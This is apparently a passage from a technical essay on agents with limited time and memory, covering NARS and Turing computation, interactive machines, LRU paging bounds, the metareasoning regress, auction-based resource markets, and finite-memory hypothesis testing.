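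Hibbard proposes a more practical approach, in which the agent learns an approximate model of itself and its environment. It calculates how valuable its past actions were and trains a model to predict the value of new ones. If past upgrades to its computer led to better results, the agent can learn to value another upgrade without simulating the faster machine. But an agent that has never had an upgrade has little evidence of what one would be worth.

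## Is managing resources still computation in Turing's sense?

NARS runs on an ordinary computer, but Wang says that it isn't computing when it answers a question. If he is right, Turing's theory doesn't cover systems that manage their own time and memory, and we have to build a theory of them from scratch. If he is wrong, the existing theory may already contain much of what we need.

### Wang's three scales

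Wang defines computation as what a textbook Turing machine does when it goes from a fixed initial state and an input to a final state and an output. He then asks whether NARS fits this definition at three scales.

A single inference step fits Turing's sense of computation. Its input is the current contents of memory, its output is the slightly changed memory, and an explicit program turns one into the other.

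The system's whole lifetime also counts as a computation in Turing's sense. The input is everything users tell the system or ask it, and the output is everything it reports. Its initial state and experience together determine what it does, even though nobody wrote a program specifically for that mapping.

Between these two scales is the single task, such as one user's question. Here, Wang argues, the description fails in several ways:

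- A task has no fixed initial state, because a question can arrive at any moment, whatever is in memory.
- It has no final state, since usually not even the designer of NARS can predict whether a better answer will follow.
- It has no algorithm of its own. NARS picks the belief for each step as it goes along, so it may answer one question well and fail on a similar one.

Suppose a user asks whether a dove is an animal. An idle NARS might answer within 20 cycles, while a NARS with 5,000 more urgent tasks might drop the question. The running time therefore isn't a function of the question's length, and Wang says computational complexity disappears at this scale. A sorting program, by contrast, takes the same number of steps to sort 3, 2, 4, 1 whatever it sorted before.

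One objection is that NARS must follow some algorithm each time it handles a question, since it carries out a definite series of steps. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, Wang replies that one could write down such an "algorithm" only afterwards, and that it wouldn't predict how NARS handles the same question next time. This is a good reply, because a record of the steps taken once isn't a method for answering the question, just as a record of a chess game isn't a method for playing chess.

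A better objection is that Wang has left out part of the input. He accepts that an anytime algorithm is an ordinary algorithm if its running time counts as an extra input. He doesn't accept this for NARS, because it can give different answers to the same question even in the same amount of time. But that difference comes from what is in its memory and what else arrives while it works, not from its random draws, which Wang says a programmer could replace with a deterministic procedure. If the memory contents and the other arrivals also count as input, they determine the answer, and Wang admits that someone who knew them fully could simulate the system step by step.

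The lack of a final state is also a weaker argument against Turing's account of computation than against the textbook one, because Turing's first example was a machine that prints digits forever.

Wang says that NARS follows algorithms for allocating resources, handling input, and carrying out each inference step, but denies that it has an algorithm for the user's problem. So even on his account, the part of the system that manages resources is computing.

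The distinction between scales is still useful. Wang applies it to an old argument that machines can't think because they always follow an algorithm, while people often solve problems without one. He points out that this compares a person at the scale of a problem with a computer at the scale of a step. At the scale of a step, a person's neurons may follow rules too.

### Wegner and Goldin on interaction

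In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, the computer scientist Peter Wegner (1996) makes the more radical claim that interactive systems can do things that no Turing machine can. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts. Driving home from work requires looking out of the window on the way, so Wegner concludes that no algorithm can do it.

Wegner's simplest example is a bank account. The request "check balance" can return 30 today and 300 tomorrow if someone makes a deposit in between, so the request alone doesn't determine the reply. He also argues more formally that no finite tape can hold the input of an interactive system, because an adversary can always add another message.

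Wegner and Dina Goldin then defined the persistent Turing machine, which receives one input after another and keeps its working tape in between. In *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, Goldin and Wegner (1998) call it more expressive than an ordinary Turing machine, but they define expressiveness by what an observer can see of a system's behaviour. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) reports that persistent machines are also more expressive than "amnesic" ones, which keep nothing between inputs.

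In the bank account example, an amnesic machine can't answer "check balance" from that request alone. If it receives the whole history, such as "deposit 50, withdraw 20, check balance", it can work out 30 without a stored total. It then computes the same function from histories to replies as the persistent machine, but does more work. If the user checks the balance after each of a million transactions, the persistent machine reads each transaction once, while the amnesic one rereads the whole history every time, for a total of about 500 billion transaction reads.

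### The critics' reply

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, show how to turn an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. They take a machine with separate tapes for input, output and working, and replace every jump to the halting state with a jump back to the start. The result is still a Turing machine, but instead of halting it reads its next input with the old contents still on its working tape.

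The same change turns the adding machine into a counter, with a few extra rules to return the head to the rightmost digit and wait for a signal. Starting from 1011, it shows 1100 after one signal and 1101 after the next. Its response depends on how many signals came before, but it still consists of a finite rule table and a tape.

Cockshott and Michaelson also imagine recording every keystroke a computer receives during its working life. An identical computer that reads the recording goes through the same states and produces the same output. This answers Wegner's point about endless input, because at any moment a machine has received only finitely many messages. But the recording exists only once the interaction is over, and the user would have typed something else if the machine had replied differently. So the argument shows that an interactive machine works in an ordinary way, but it doesn't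 show that the machine could have done without the user.

They do concede to Wegner that a computer without input is limited in how much information it can store. By their reckoning, if it starts with a blank disk and a program of 2^19 bits (64 kilobytes), it can never put more than about 2^19 bits of information on that disk, however large the disk is. A computer that receives input has no such limit.

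In a later paper, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin claim that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages. A language here is any set of strings, such as the set of all programs that halt, which no Turing machine can decide. A machine could decide this set if its surroundings already contained the answers. Wegner's 1996 paper describes machines that repeat their input, and compares them to someone who plays two chess masters without knowing chess. This person wins half the games by copying each master's moves to the other board, so all the skill comes from the masters.

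Aaronson makes fun of this kind of claim in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*. A Turing machine can't toast bread either, but nobody needs a new theory of computation for that, because you can connect the machine to a toaster.

### What can be computed, what is convenient, and what people ask

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the usual form of the thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Neither NARS nor the persistent machine is a counterexample, since an ordinary Turing machine with the same inputs can reproduce what they do. So if someone who says that managing resources isn't computation is making a claim about computability, these systems don't support it.

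Machines without a final state complicate the question. Wang describes a procedure for the halting problem that first outputs "no", then runs the given program and changes its output to "yes" if the program stops. Its last output is always correct, although no Turing machine can decide halting. But the user can never be sure that a "no" is the last output. Whether this counts as solving the problem depends on whether an answer has to be recognisable as final. The procedure runs on any computer with enough memory.

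The claim may instead be that Turing machines are an awkward way to describe such systems, which is true and which hardly anyone disputes. Vijay D'Silva, a computer scientist who commented under Aaronson's post, said that Turing machines can simulate every formal model of interaction but are inconvenient for studying it, because encoding details hide the interesting questions. Aaronson agreed that they fail to capture some fundamental aspects of computing satisfactorily. D'Silva thought the two sides meant different things by "more" when they argued over whether there is more to computation than Turing machines.

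A third claim is that the theory influences what people study. If a computation by definition goes from an input to an output, people naturally ask how many steps it takes. The definition gives them no reason to ask which of 5,000 waiting questions should get the next step. Wang concludes that systems like NARS need new theories that assume insufficient knowledge and resources from the beginning.

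This claim is the most relevant to managing time and memory, and the simulation argument doesn't address it. The research theorists have done is better evidence. Aaronson points out that interactive proofs, cryptographic protocols and communication between several parties were major research topics for two decades, so putting Turing machines at the centre of the field did not stop people from studying interaction. Memory management also has its own theory within the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before receiving the next.

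### Paging

A computer's fast memory is much smaller than its slow storage, so the computer has to keep choosing what to hold in fast memory. *Online Paging and Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2014) presents the standard model. Data comes in equal-sized blocks called pages, and the fast memory has room for k of them. A program requests one page at a time. If the page is not in fast memory, the computer fetches it from storage, which counts as one fault, and must drop another page if the memory is full. The aim is to minimize faults.

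If all future requests are known, the best choice is to drop the page whose next request is furthest away, which is Belady's rule. A real computer doesn't have this information, so it may instead drop the page that has gone longest without a request. This rule is called least recently used (LRU).

Suppose the fast memory holds three pages and only four pages exist, A, B, C and D. It starts with A, B and C, last used in that order. An adversary who knows the LRU rule always requests the missing page, which produces the sequence D, A, B, C, D, A, B and so on.

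| Request | LRU drops | Belady's rule drops |
|---|---|---|
| D | A | C |
| A | B | no fault |
| B | C | no fault |
| C | D | B |
| D | A | no fault |
| A | B | no fault |
| B | C | A |

LRU has a fault on every request and Belady's rule on every third one. After 12 requests, they have 12 faults and 4.

The same adversary defeats every deterministic rule. With k + 1 pages and room for k, one page is always missing, and the adversary can always work out which one and request it. Belady's rule does much better on the same sequence. When it has a fault, it can drop any of k pages, so it drops one that the next k − 1 requests don't include. That page is then the only one missing, so those requests cause no faults. Starting from a full memory, Belady's rule has at most one fault in every k requests.

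Theorists measure an online rule by its competitive ratio, the largest ratio, over all sequences of requests, between its faults and those of the best rule that knows the future. They usually ignore a fixed number of extra faults. The adversary argument proves that no deterministic online rule has a ratio below k.

More computing power would not help, because the rule would still have no information about future requests. However long it computed before each choice, the adversary would still request the missing page. Choosing at random does help, because the adversary no longer knows which page is missing. Roughgarden notes that the best randomised rules have a ratio on the order of log k.

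### Sleator and Tarjan's theorem

Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, proved that LRU never causes more than about k times as many faults as the best rule with full knowledge of the future, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee a better ratio.

The proof divides the sequence of requests into blocks. Each block ends just before the request that would add a (k + 1)th different page. For example, with k = 3, the first block of the requests A, B, A, C, D, B, D, A, C is A, B, A, C. The second is D, B, D, A, and the third starts at the final C.

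LRU has at most k faults in a block, because each of the block's k different pages causes at most one. Once LRU has fetched a page, it keeps that page until the program has requested k other pages, which can't happen within the same block.

The best rule must have at least one fault for each block except perhaps the last. Just after the first request in the example, its memory holds A and two other pages. The rest of the block and the first request of the next one are for B, C and D, so at least one of those three pages is missing from memory. With b blocks, LRU has at most b · k faults and the best rule has at least b − 1, so the ratio of these bounds approaches k as the sequence gets longer.

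A factor of k is useless as a prediction. If the memory holds 1,000 pages, the theorem allows LRU 1,000 times as many faults as the best rule, while Roughgarden says that in practice it isn't much worse than the best. The theorem becomes more informative if the rival has less memory. Suppose the rival has room for h pages, where h is at most k. After the first request in a block it holds that page and at most h − 1 others, and k different pages follow. It therefore has at least k − h + 1 faults where LRU has at most k, so the ratio is at most

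k / (k − h + 1)

According to van Stee's *Approximations- und Online-Algorithmen*, this holds for any sequence if we allow LRU at most k extra faults for the last block. For an LRU memory of 1,000 pages, the formula gives these figures.

| Pages in the rival's memory | LRU's faults, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 1,000 |
| 900 | at most 9.9 |
| 750 | at most 4.0 |
| 500 | at most 2.0 |

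LRU has at most about twice as many page faults as an algorithm that is given all the requests in advance but has half as much memory.

An engineer can use this result, even though it may seem unfair to compare LRU with an ideal rule that has less memory. If a rule with perfect foresight and 4 gigabytes would cause one fault in 10,000 requests, LRU with 8 gigabytes will cause no more than about two. Roughgarden recommends first finding how much memory an ideal rule would need and then doubling it.

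The result also helps compare LRU with the best rule given the same memory. Suppose doubling the memory from k to 2k pages reduces LRU's faults by no more than half. With 2k pages, LRU has at most twice as many faults as the best rule with k, so with k pages it has at most four times as many as the best rule with k. If doubling reduces the faults by more than half, LRU may be far from the best at that size, but this can't happen at many sizes, because ten such doublings would leave less than a thousandth of the original faults. Roughgarden describes a theorem by Neal Young that makes this precise. For every sequence of requests, LRU is either close to the best rule or has few faults in absolute terms for most memory sizes.

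### Keeping a list in order

Sleator and Tarjan also studied how to arrange items in memory so that a program finds the useful ones quickly. The program searches a list from the front, so reaching the item in position i takes i steps. It may then move that item closer to the front without adding to the step count. They proved that always moving the item all the way to the front takes at most about twice as many steps as any other method, including methods that are given all future requests in advance.

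A more cautious rule, which swaps the requested item with the one just ahead of it, can be far worse. Suppose a list has 100 items and a program requests the last two alternately, 1,000 times in all. Under the cautious rule, the two items keep swapping places at the end of the list, so each request takes 100 steps and the total is 100,000. If the program moves each requested item to the front instead, the first two requests take 100 steps each and the rest take 2 each, for a total of 2,196.

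NARS does something similar when it raises the priority of a belief that has just helped answer a question. Sleator and Tarjan's theorem doesn't apply to NARS, because its memory isn't a simple list, but it shows that one can judge a rule of this kind mathematically without knowing what the system will need next.

### What the model takes as given

These theorems meet part of Wang's demand. They assume that memory is too small, the future is unknown and the choice can't wait, and they give exact results. Classical methods can therefore analyse resource management, at least when the choice is as simple as which page to drop.

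The competitive ratio is a crude measure, however, because it can fail to distinguish LRU from a worse rule. A rule that empties the whole memory whenever it needs room never has fewer faults than LRU and usually has more, yet Roughgarden shows that its competitive ratio is also k.

The model also assumes that the program makes the same requests whatever the rule keeps. This is reasonable for a computer's fast memory, since what is kept there affects only how quickly the program gets its data. It isn't reasonable for an agent like NARS, because what NARS keeps affects which questions come up next. If it has forgotten that a dove is a bird, for example, it won't go on to ask whether a bird is an animal.

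The paging model also counts every fault equally, and no fault is permanent, because slow storage keeps a copy of every page. The agent with the full disk can't recover a photograph it has deleted, and the model gives it no way to account for that.

Finally, the model counts only faults, not the time spent running the rule itself. At every request, LRU has to update its record of which page was used last, even when there is no fault. A cleverer rule that tried to predict the next thousand requests would score better in the model whenever it avoided a single fault, even if the prediction took longer than fetching the page.

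## Who pays for the managing?

Any system that manages its time and memory uses some of both to do it, even just to choose which page to drop from memory. To use them well, it would first have to decide how much managing to do, and that decision takes time too.

### Deciding how to decide

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. According to expected-utility theory, this person should act on everything that follows from what they know. They should therefore compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with this question and explains how the obvious answer leads to a regress:

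1. The agent has to choose an action, and finding the best one takes computation.
2. It should therefore choose the best procedure for finding an action, counting the cost of running it. But finding the best procedure takes computation too.
3. It should therefore choose the best procedure for finding a procedure, and so on without end.

An agent that never stops deciding how to decide never acts, so at some level it has to pick a procedure without having shown that the procedure is a good choice. Working out the value of a computation doesn't end this regress, because that calculation also takes time and memory.

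Managing can use more time than it saves. Suppose a program has two methods for solving a problem, and which one is faster depends on the problem. On small problems, the faster method takes 6 seconds and the slower one takes 10. One problem in 20 is large, and on those the faster method takes 60 seconds and the slower one takes 100. The program can pick a method at random, or it can first run a 3-second analysis that identifies the faster one. It can also check the problem's size and run the analysis only on large problems.

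| Rule | Average time per problem |
|---|---|
| Pick at random | 11.60 seconds |
| Always analyse | 11.70 seconds |
| Check the size (1 second), analyse only large problems | 11.75 seconds |
| Check the size (0.1 seconds), analyse only large problems | 10.85 seconds |

The analysis takes 3 seconds and saves 2.9 seconds on average. The slower size check, meant to prevent this waste, takes 1 second and saves only 0.95. Anyone who has the table can see that the faster check is worthwhile, but the program would have to work out the table for itself, which would take still more time.

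When there is a deadline, time spent on managing can also leave too little time for the best plan. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that plans delivery routes in three cities overnight. The longer it computes, the better the routes. With six hours of computing, it can save 4 units of money by spending all six on the third city, but with five hours it can save at most 2.5. If a scheduler uses one of the six hours to find the best plan, too little time remains to carry it out.

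### How hard it is to schedule well

The regress can do harm because scheduling is not always much easier than the work it schedules. If it were, the higher levels would soon need almost no time or memory. Russell and Subramanian remark that choosing the best computations is often harder than the problem those computations are meant to solve, and there are proofs that it can be very hard.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time among anytime algorithms is NP-complete, even if the agent can predict exactly how much each algorithm will improve its answer. Solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them. NP-completeness means that such a method would also give one for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

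The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the corresponding scheduling problem, each algorithm goes through a set-up period without improving its answer, then improves it by 1 per step up to some maximum. The length of the set-up period stands for an item's weight, and the maximum stands for its value. Choosing which algorithms to set up is then the same as choosing which items to pack.

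Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure avoids this difficulty by requiring that each extra minute of computation improve the result by no more than the minute before. Conitzer and Sandholm agree that returns tend to diminish, but point out that many algorithms have a set-up phase. Some also start improving again after a standstill, when they switch to a different kind of change.

Even without diminishing returns, moderately sized problems are manageable. For m algorithms and N steps of computing time, filling in a table of the best results takes about m · N² operations. With 100 algorithms and 1,000 steps, that is 100 million operations. If each step is a second of computing, a computer that does a billion operations a second needs 0.1 seconds to schedule about 17 minutes of work. If each step is a single operation, the scheduling takes 100,000 times as long as the work. Careful scheduling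 can therefore make sense for large pieces of work, but not for single operations.

Managing computation is harder still when its results are uncertain. Conitzer and Sandholm show that choosing which options to evaluate is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even if each evaluation is a single test with two possible results. Choosing tests to identify the agent's situation is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory).

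The best first step depends on how many steps can follow. In one example, a robot finds a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should find out whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on the result.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers agents that plan while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover can either run one more instruction of its planning program or take the action the program currently recommends. Finding the best way to alternate between the two is itself a planning problem, in which each state combines a state of the world with a stage of the planning program. With 1,000 states of the world and a program that runs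 for a million instructions, there are a billion combinations.

Lin proves that solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end. (This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness results, because running the planning program to the end may already take exponential time.) However, the method in the proof finds the program's stages by running it to the end, and by then the rover has solved the original problem and has no planning left to schedule. Lin doesn't show that every method must run the program to the end, but says one can't rule this out without further assumptions about the program.

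Lin therefore uses approximations that treat the next step of planning as the agent's last, much like Russell and Wefald's one-step rule, and repeats the estimate at every step. This makes metareasoning practical, but the agent may miss improvements that take several steps of planning.

### Lipman's limit

Lipman asks whether a theorist can, without contradiction, describe an agent with limited reasoning and assume that it chooses optimally. He doesn't offer the agent a way out of the regress.

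In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a second prize, which is $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Like Halpern and Pass, Lipman lets the agent be uncertain about a mathematical fact. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, each prize is worth $100 on average. A free test would raise its expected winnings to $150, so testing the number is another option to consider.

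But the agent may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. The agent can look into that too, for instance by buying a book of algorithms, but it may be unsure whether the book is worth buying. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which brings further options.

Lipman looks for a set of options O that no longer grows:

O = D(U(O))

Here U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives all the options the agent has under that uncertainty, including every way of reducing it. If the equation holds, O already contains every way the agent could investigate its own options.

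Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is generally not enough to reach such a set. A procedure could investigate a question from each level in turn and never stop. No finite level contains this procedure, because it uses computations from all of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, numbering them with the ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers.

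He proves that the growth eventually stops. There is a limit to how many different courses a single procedure can take, and so to how many levels it can draw on. If the sequence of levels is long enough, no procedure can draw on levels all the way up, so every procedure must already have appeared at some lower level.

The theorem needs few conditions. Adding options must not change how the agent sees the old ones, and a single computation must not reveal too many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, although the limit can be infinite. If computations have finitely many possible results, draw on finitely many levels and must end within a fixed number of steps, the ordinary sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on is long enough.

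Lipman argues that once the set is complete, the only reasonable assumption is that the agent picks the option that seems best to it. A theorist can therefore assume that a limited agent chooses optimally by its own judgment, without explaining how it chose its decision method.

Lipman's result gives the agent no procedure, because the theorist, not the agent, works through the levels. Lipman calls the result "nonconstructive" because it proves that a suitable set exists without showing how to build it. He also takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given, though they may be badly wrong. Even in the complete set, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

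The most serious objection is that the final choice uses no resources. The agent has a possibly infinite set of options and somehow picks the one that looks best. Lipman replies that nothing else could explain why an agent chooses as it does, which is a reasonable answer for an economist describing people. But a programmer has to write the code that makes the choice, and that code takes time to run.

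The theory also predicts little unless one knows the agent's first impressions. Lipman suggests that in a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice if the second strategy on the list is always better than the first, but may well miss it if the better strategy is in row 20,000.

### Paying before the program runs

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress at run time by having a designer compare whole programs beforehand. For the mail sorter, this search takes only about 1.3 million steps for 40 networks. If the gaps between letters follow an exponential distribution, a faster method takes on the order of n² steps for n networks, or about 1,600 for 40. But John Binder showed in 1994 that, even for a machine this simple, if the designer can only look up the probability of a deadline one moment at a time, every method needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

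The search is worth paying for if

N · g > S

where N is the number of decisions the program will make, g is the average gain per decision, and S is the cost of the search in the same units. In the example with three networks, the best sequence gives one more correct reading in every 20 letters than the best single network. If finding the better program costs as much as 1,000 correct readings are worth, the search pays for itself after 20,000 letters. At an average of 5 seconds per letter, this takes a little over a day. If the pattern of arrivals changes every day and the designer has to start again, the search never pays.

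Relying on a designer only moves the regress, because the designer also has limited time and must decide how long to search. The move still helps, because the sorter can use the result thousands of times and no letter is waiting while the designer works. Neither advantage applies to an unexpected decision that the agent will face only once. Russell and Subramanian note that for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality and metalevel rationality coincide.

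Evolution or training can also do the search for a good design. With evolution, earlier generations do the searching, and they may not find the best design because finding a good one can be provably intractable. Training mostly uses data and computing time before the system starts work. By a standard statistical bound, estimating a network's accuracy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,000 test letters, and halving that margin takes four times as many. An agent that keeps learning while it works has to use some of its own running time to do so.

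The owner can also buy a computer four times as fast and run Russell and Subramanian's universal program on it, instead of a program designed for particular deadlines.

### A cheap rule that nobody checks

A system can also end the regress by following a fixed rule that never evaluates itself. NARS does this when it draws its next task by priority, which takes about the same time in every cycle. If a rule takes 1 microsecond before every 99 microseconds of work, it uses 1% of the machine's time however long the machine runs.

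This limits the resources used for managing, but not how bad the choices can be. Suppose a computer gives 1,000 programs turns of 10 milliseconds each. Choosing the next program takes almost no time, but a program with an urgent task may have to wait 10 seconds for its turn.

Sometimes a proof can show that this damage is limited, as Sleator and Tarjan's theorems do for some simple rules for managing memory. The limit holds without the computer having to check the proof.

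### Markets for processor time and memory

In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) propose letting each program decide what to bid for the resources it needs, so that no central scheduler has to estimate what every task is worth.

An auction program sells the processor's time in short slices. For each slice, the highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders therefore have no reason to guess what others will bid, and can bid what the slice is worth to them.

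But a program can't raise its bid unless it is running, and it can't run until it wins a slice of processor time. Drexler and Miller compare this to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". In their solution, each program sets a starting bid and an "escalator", which automatically raises the bid at a fixed rate until the program wins. With a cap on starting bids, every program that uses the fastest escalator will eventually run, as long as it has enough money.

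Suppose five programs use an escalator that adds 2 to their bid per slice, ten use one that adds 1, and each program's bid returns to zero after its turn. The price settles at about 20, the total rise in bids during one slice. Each program's share of the time is its rate divided by the price, so the faster bidders get about 10% each and the slower ones about 5%.

The auction takes little time. Finding the highest bid requires comparing only the top bid on each escalator, however many programs are waiting. Adding a bid to an escalator that already holds 1,000 takes about 10 steps. When a program places a bid, the auction program deducts the handling cost from the bidder's account.

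Programs and stored data also pay rent for the memory they occupy, at a price set by auction. Software that others rely on can charge them for each use or a regular fee for staying available. If it can't pay its rent, it loses its space.

Charging rent for memory is a way to reclaim memory that nobody needs. Suppose three programs on three companies' computers refer to one another, but nothing else refers to them. A system that keeps everything that something refers to will keep all three forever. Under the rental scheme, the three can pass money around, but none comes in from outside. If they have 30 units between them and each pays 1 unit of rent per period, at least one will be unable to pay after ten periods. The companies don't have to show each other what is on their computers.

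When several programs rely on the same software, each benefits if the others pay to keep it in memory. Drexler and Miller therefore treat each payment as an investment. Users report how often they expect to use the software and pay a proportional share of the memory fee. Every later use carries a surcharge, which goes to those who paid.

Suppose the fee is 10 and one user will use the software five times. The others will use it five times in total and report this correctly. That user's net cost is 5 if it reports five uses, 10 if it reports none, and 6.25 if it reports 15, so an accurate report is the cheapest. But if the others' reports are wrong and the user knows how they are wrong, it can gain by giving a wrong report too.

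The main weakness of such a market is that every program has to decide what to bid, and working out a good bid can be as hard as scheduling. Drexler and Miller's default strategy is to bid zero on the fastest escalator, which requires no calculation. If every program does this, they simply take turns, and the market does the same job as a fixed rule with slightly more overhead. It does better only if some programs use computation to choose their bids, and those programs have to decide how much computation is worthwhile.

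The designer also has to set the speeds of the escalators and the cap on starting bids, and Drexler and Miller leave open how to do this. They don't recommend charging rent to very small pieces of software, because the bookkeeping overhead would be too high.

### When the regress is fatal

An agent can never act if it must first justify every choice, including its choice of how to justify things, because this leads to an infinite regress. Every level of justification takes at least the minimum time a computer needs for one step, so infinitely many levels would take forever. If each level could instead take half as long as the one below, all of them together would finish in twice the time of the first.

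The complexity results rule out a scheduler that quickly finds the best division of time in every case, unless every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution. They don't rule out schedulers that are optimal in special cases, such as Dean and Boddy's, or approximate ones.

Otherwise, the regress shows only that an agent must start with some rule that it hasn't justified at run time. This is true of every program, since its first instruction has to run before the program can evaluate anything. A designer may have tested the rule or proved something about it beforehand, and the agent may be able to evaluate and replace it later, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can. The choice of the first rule matters more the longer the agent has to rely on it. An agent that has half an hour to buy food before the shops close may have to rely on it the whole time.

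## Do limited agents approach the unlimited ideal as their resources grow?

Hutter's plan to start by defining the ideal agent makes most sense if agents come steadily closer to that ideal as they gain time and memory. Wang argues that they need not. Theorists have worked out what happens in some simple cases involving memory, games and belief, and the answers differ greatly.

### Telling two coins apart

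Someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and an agent has to say which coin was picked. With unlimited memory, the agent can count heads and tails, and its chance of being wrong shrinks towards zero as the tosses go on.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent can do with only m memory states. After each toss, the agent moves to a state that depends only on its present state, the toss and perhaps a random draw. Each state has a fixed answer attached, and the rules never change. For these two coins, however many tosses the agent sees, its long-run error cannot fall below

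1 / (1 + 1.5^(m−1))

where 1.5 is 0.6/0.4, the ratio of the two coins' chances of landing heads.

| Memory states | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30.8% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 0.23% |

The two-state case is easy to check. Name each state after its answer, "60% coin" or "40% coin". In the long run, the machine enters the "60% coin" state as often as it leaves, so the odds of finding it there are

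odds = (chance of entering from the other state) / (chance of leaving)

Replacing the 40% coin with the 60% coin makes a head 1.5 times as likely and a tail less likely, so it can raise the chance of entering by at most a factor of 1.5. For the same reason, it can cut the chance of leaving by at most a factor of 1.5, so the odds differ between the two coins by at most a factor of 2.25.

A machine that is right 60% of the time with either coin already has odds of 1.5 to 1 with one coin and 1 to 1.5 with the other, which differ by exactly 2.25. So 40% is the lowest possible error. The machine that remembers only the last toss achieves it, by answering "60% coin" after a head and "40% coin" after a tail. (A machine that never leaves one of its states ends up there with either coin, or never moves at all, and is wrong half the time.)

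Each extra state allows another factor of 2.25 between the odds, which is where the exponent m − 1 comes from.

### Why larger machines randomise

With three states in a row, the obvious machine moves up one state on a head and down one on a tail, and stays put if it is already at the end. With the 60% coin, it spends its time in the bottom, middle and top states in the proportions 4 : 6 : 9. The middle state's answer is right for only one of the coins, so on average it is wrong half the time. The machine's error rate is therefore (4 + 3)/19, or 36.8%, well above the limit of 30.8%.

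The machine does better if it spends less time in the middle state. Suppose that when it is in an end state and a toss points the other way, it leaves with a probability of only one in a hundred. The ratio of time in the top state to time in the bottom state is still 9 to 4, but the machine now spends less than half a percent of its time in the middle state, and the error falls to 30.9%.

If the machine leaves its end states even more rarely, the error gets closer to the limit but never reaches it. If it never leaves them, the first toss from the middle permanently settles the answer, and the error jumps back to 40%. Hellman and Cover note that, in general, no optimal machine exists. Russell and Subramanian could guarantee a best program for every finite machine because such a machine can hold only finitely many programs. Here, the number of states is finite, but a designer can choose among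 infinitely many probabilities.

Randomising saves little memory in this example. A formula in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) gives a row of eight states without randomisation an error of 16.5%, the same as the limit for five states with it. Hellman proves that, for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory.

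*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that the number of states a deterministic machine needs to match a two-state randomized one has no upper limit across problems. Suppose a part fails one test in 100 if it is worn and one in 10,000 if it is sound. A two-state randomized machine can switch to "worn" after any failure and switch back to "sound" with probability 1/1,000 after each passed test. It is wrong about 9% of the time, whether the part is worn or sound. A deterministic machine that counts the tests since the last failure needs about 180 states for the same average error. If failures were ten times rarer for both kinds of part, the randomized machine would still need only two states, but the counting machine would need about 1,800.

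The random draws have to come from outside the memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020) note in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that a machine could extract random bits from the tosses, but would then need memory to store them.

A count of a machine's states can leave out the much larger memory needed to keep a clock. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes a machine by Thomas Cover whose rules may depend on the number of coin tosses so far. It needs only four states to drive its error to zero, and a later version needs three.

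Cover's machine stores its current answer and whether the present run of equal tosses is unbroken. It checks for longer and longer runs, alternating between heads and tails, and updates its answer whenever it completes one. If the run on attempt i has length log₂ i, the 60% coin produces a run of heads with probability about i^(−0.74) and a run of tails with probability about i^(−1.32). Over all attempts, the probabilities for heads add up to infinity, while those for tails have a finite sum. The machine therefore completes infinitely many runs of heads but only finitely many of tails, and from some point on its answer stays correct. But the method requires a count of the tosses, which takes more and more memory.

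The original formula still holds when the coin's bias changes between tosses. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary who sees all the agent's past states choose the bias before each toss. If the adversary must stay between 60% and 80% heads under one hypothesis and between 20% and 40% under the other, their theorem gives the same lowest error as for two fixed coins at 60% and 40%. For more complicated sets of choices, their upper and lower bounds differ by at most one memory state.

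### Three ways to shrink the same ideal

The unlimited agent's answer depends only on whether heads or tails is ahead. It could work this out by storing every toss, by counting tosses and heads, or by tracking the lead alone. With unlimited memory, all three methods always give the same answer. With 1,024 states, or ten bits, they give very different results:

| What the agent keeps | Long-run error |
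|---|---|
| The last 10 tosses | about 27% |
| The number of tosses and of heads, for the first 43 tosses | about 9% |
| The lead of heads over tails, up to a maximum | about 1 in 10^90 |

Counting takes many states because the agent needs a separate one for every combination of tosses and heads. Tracking the lead takes only a row of states, and the agent can keep using new tosses forever.

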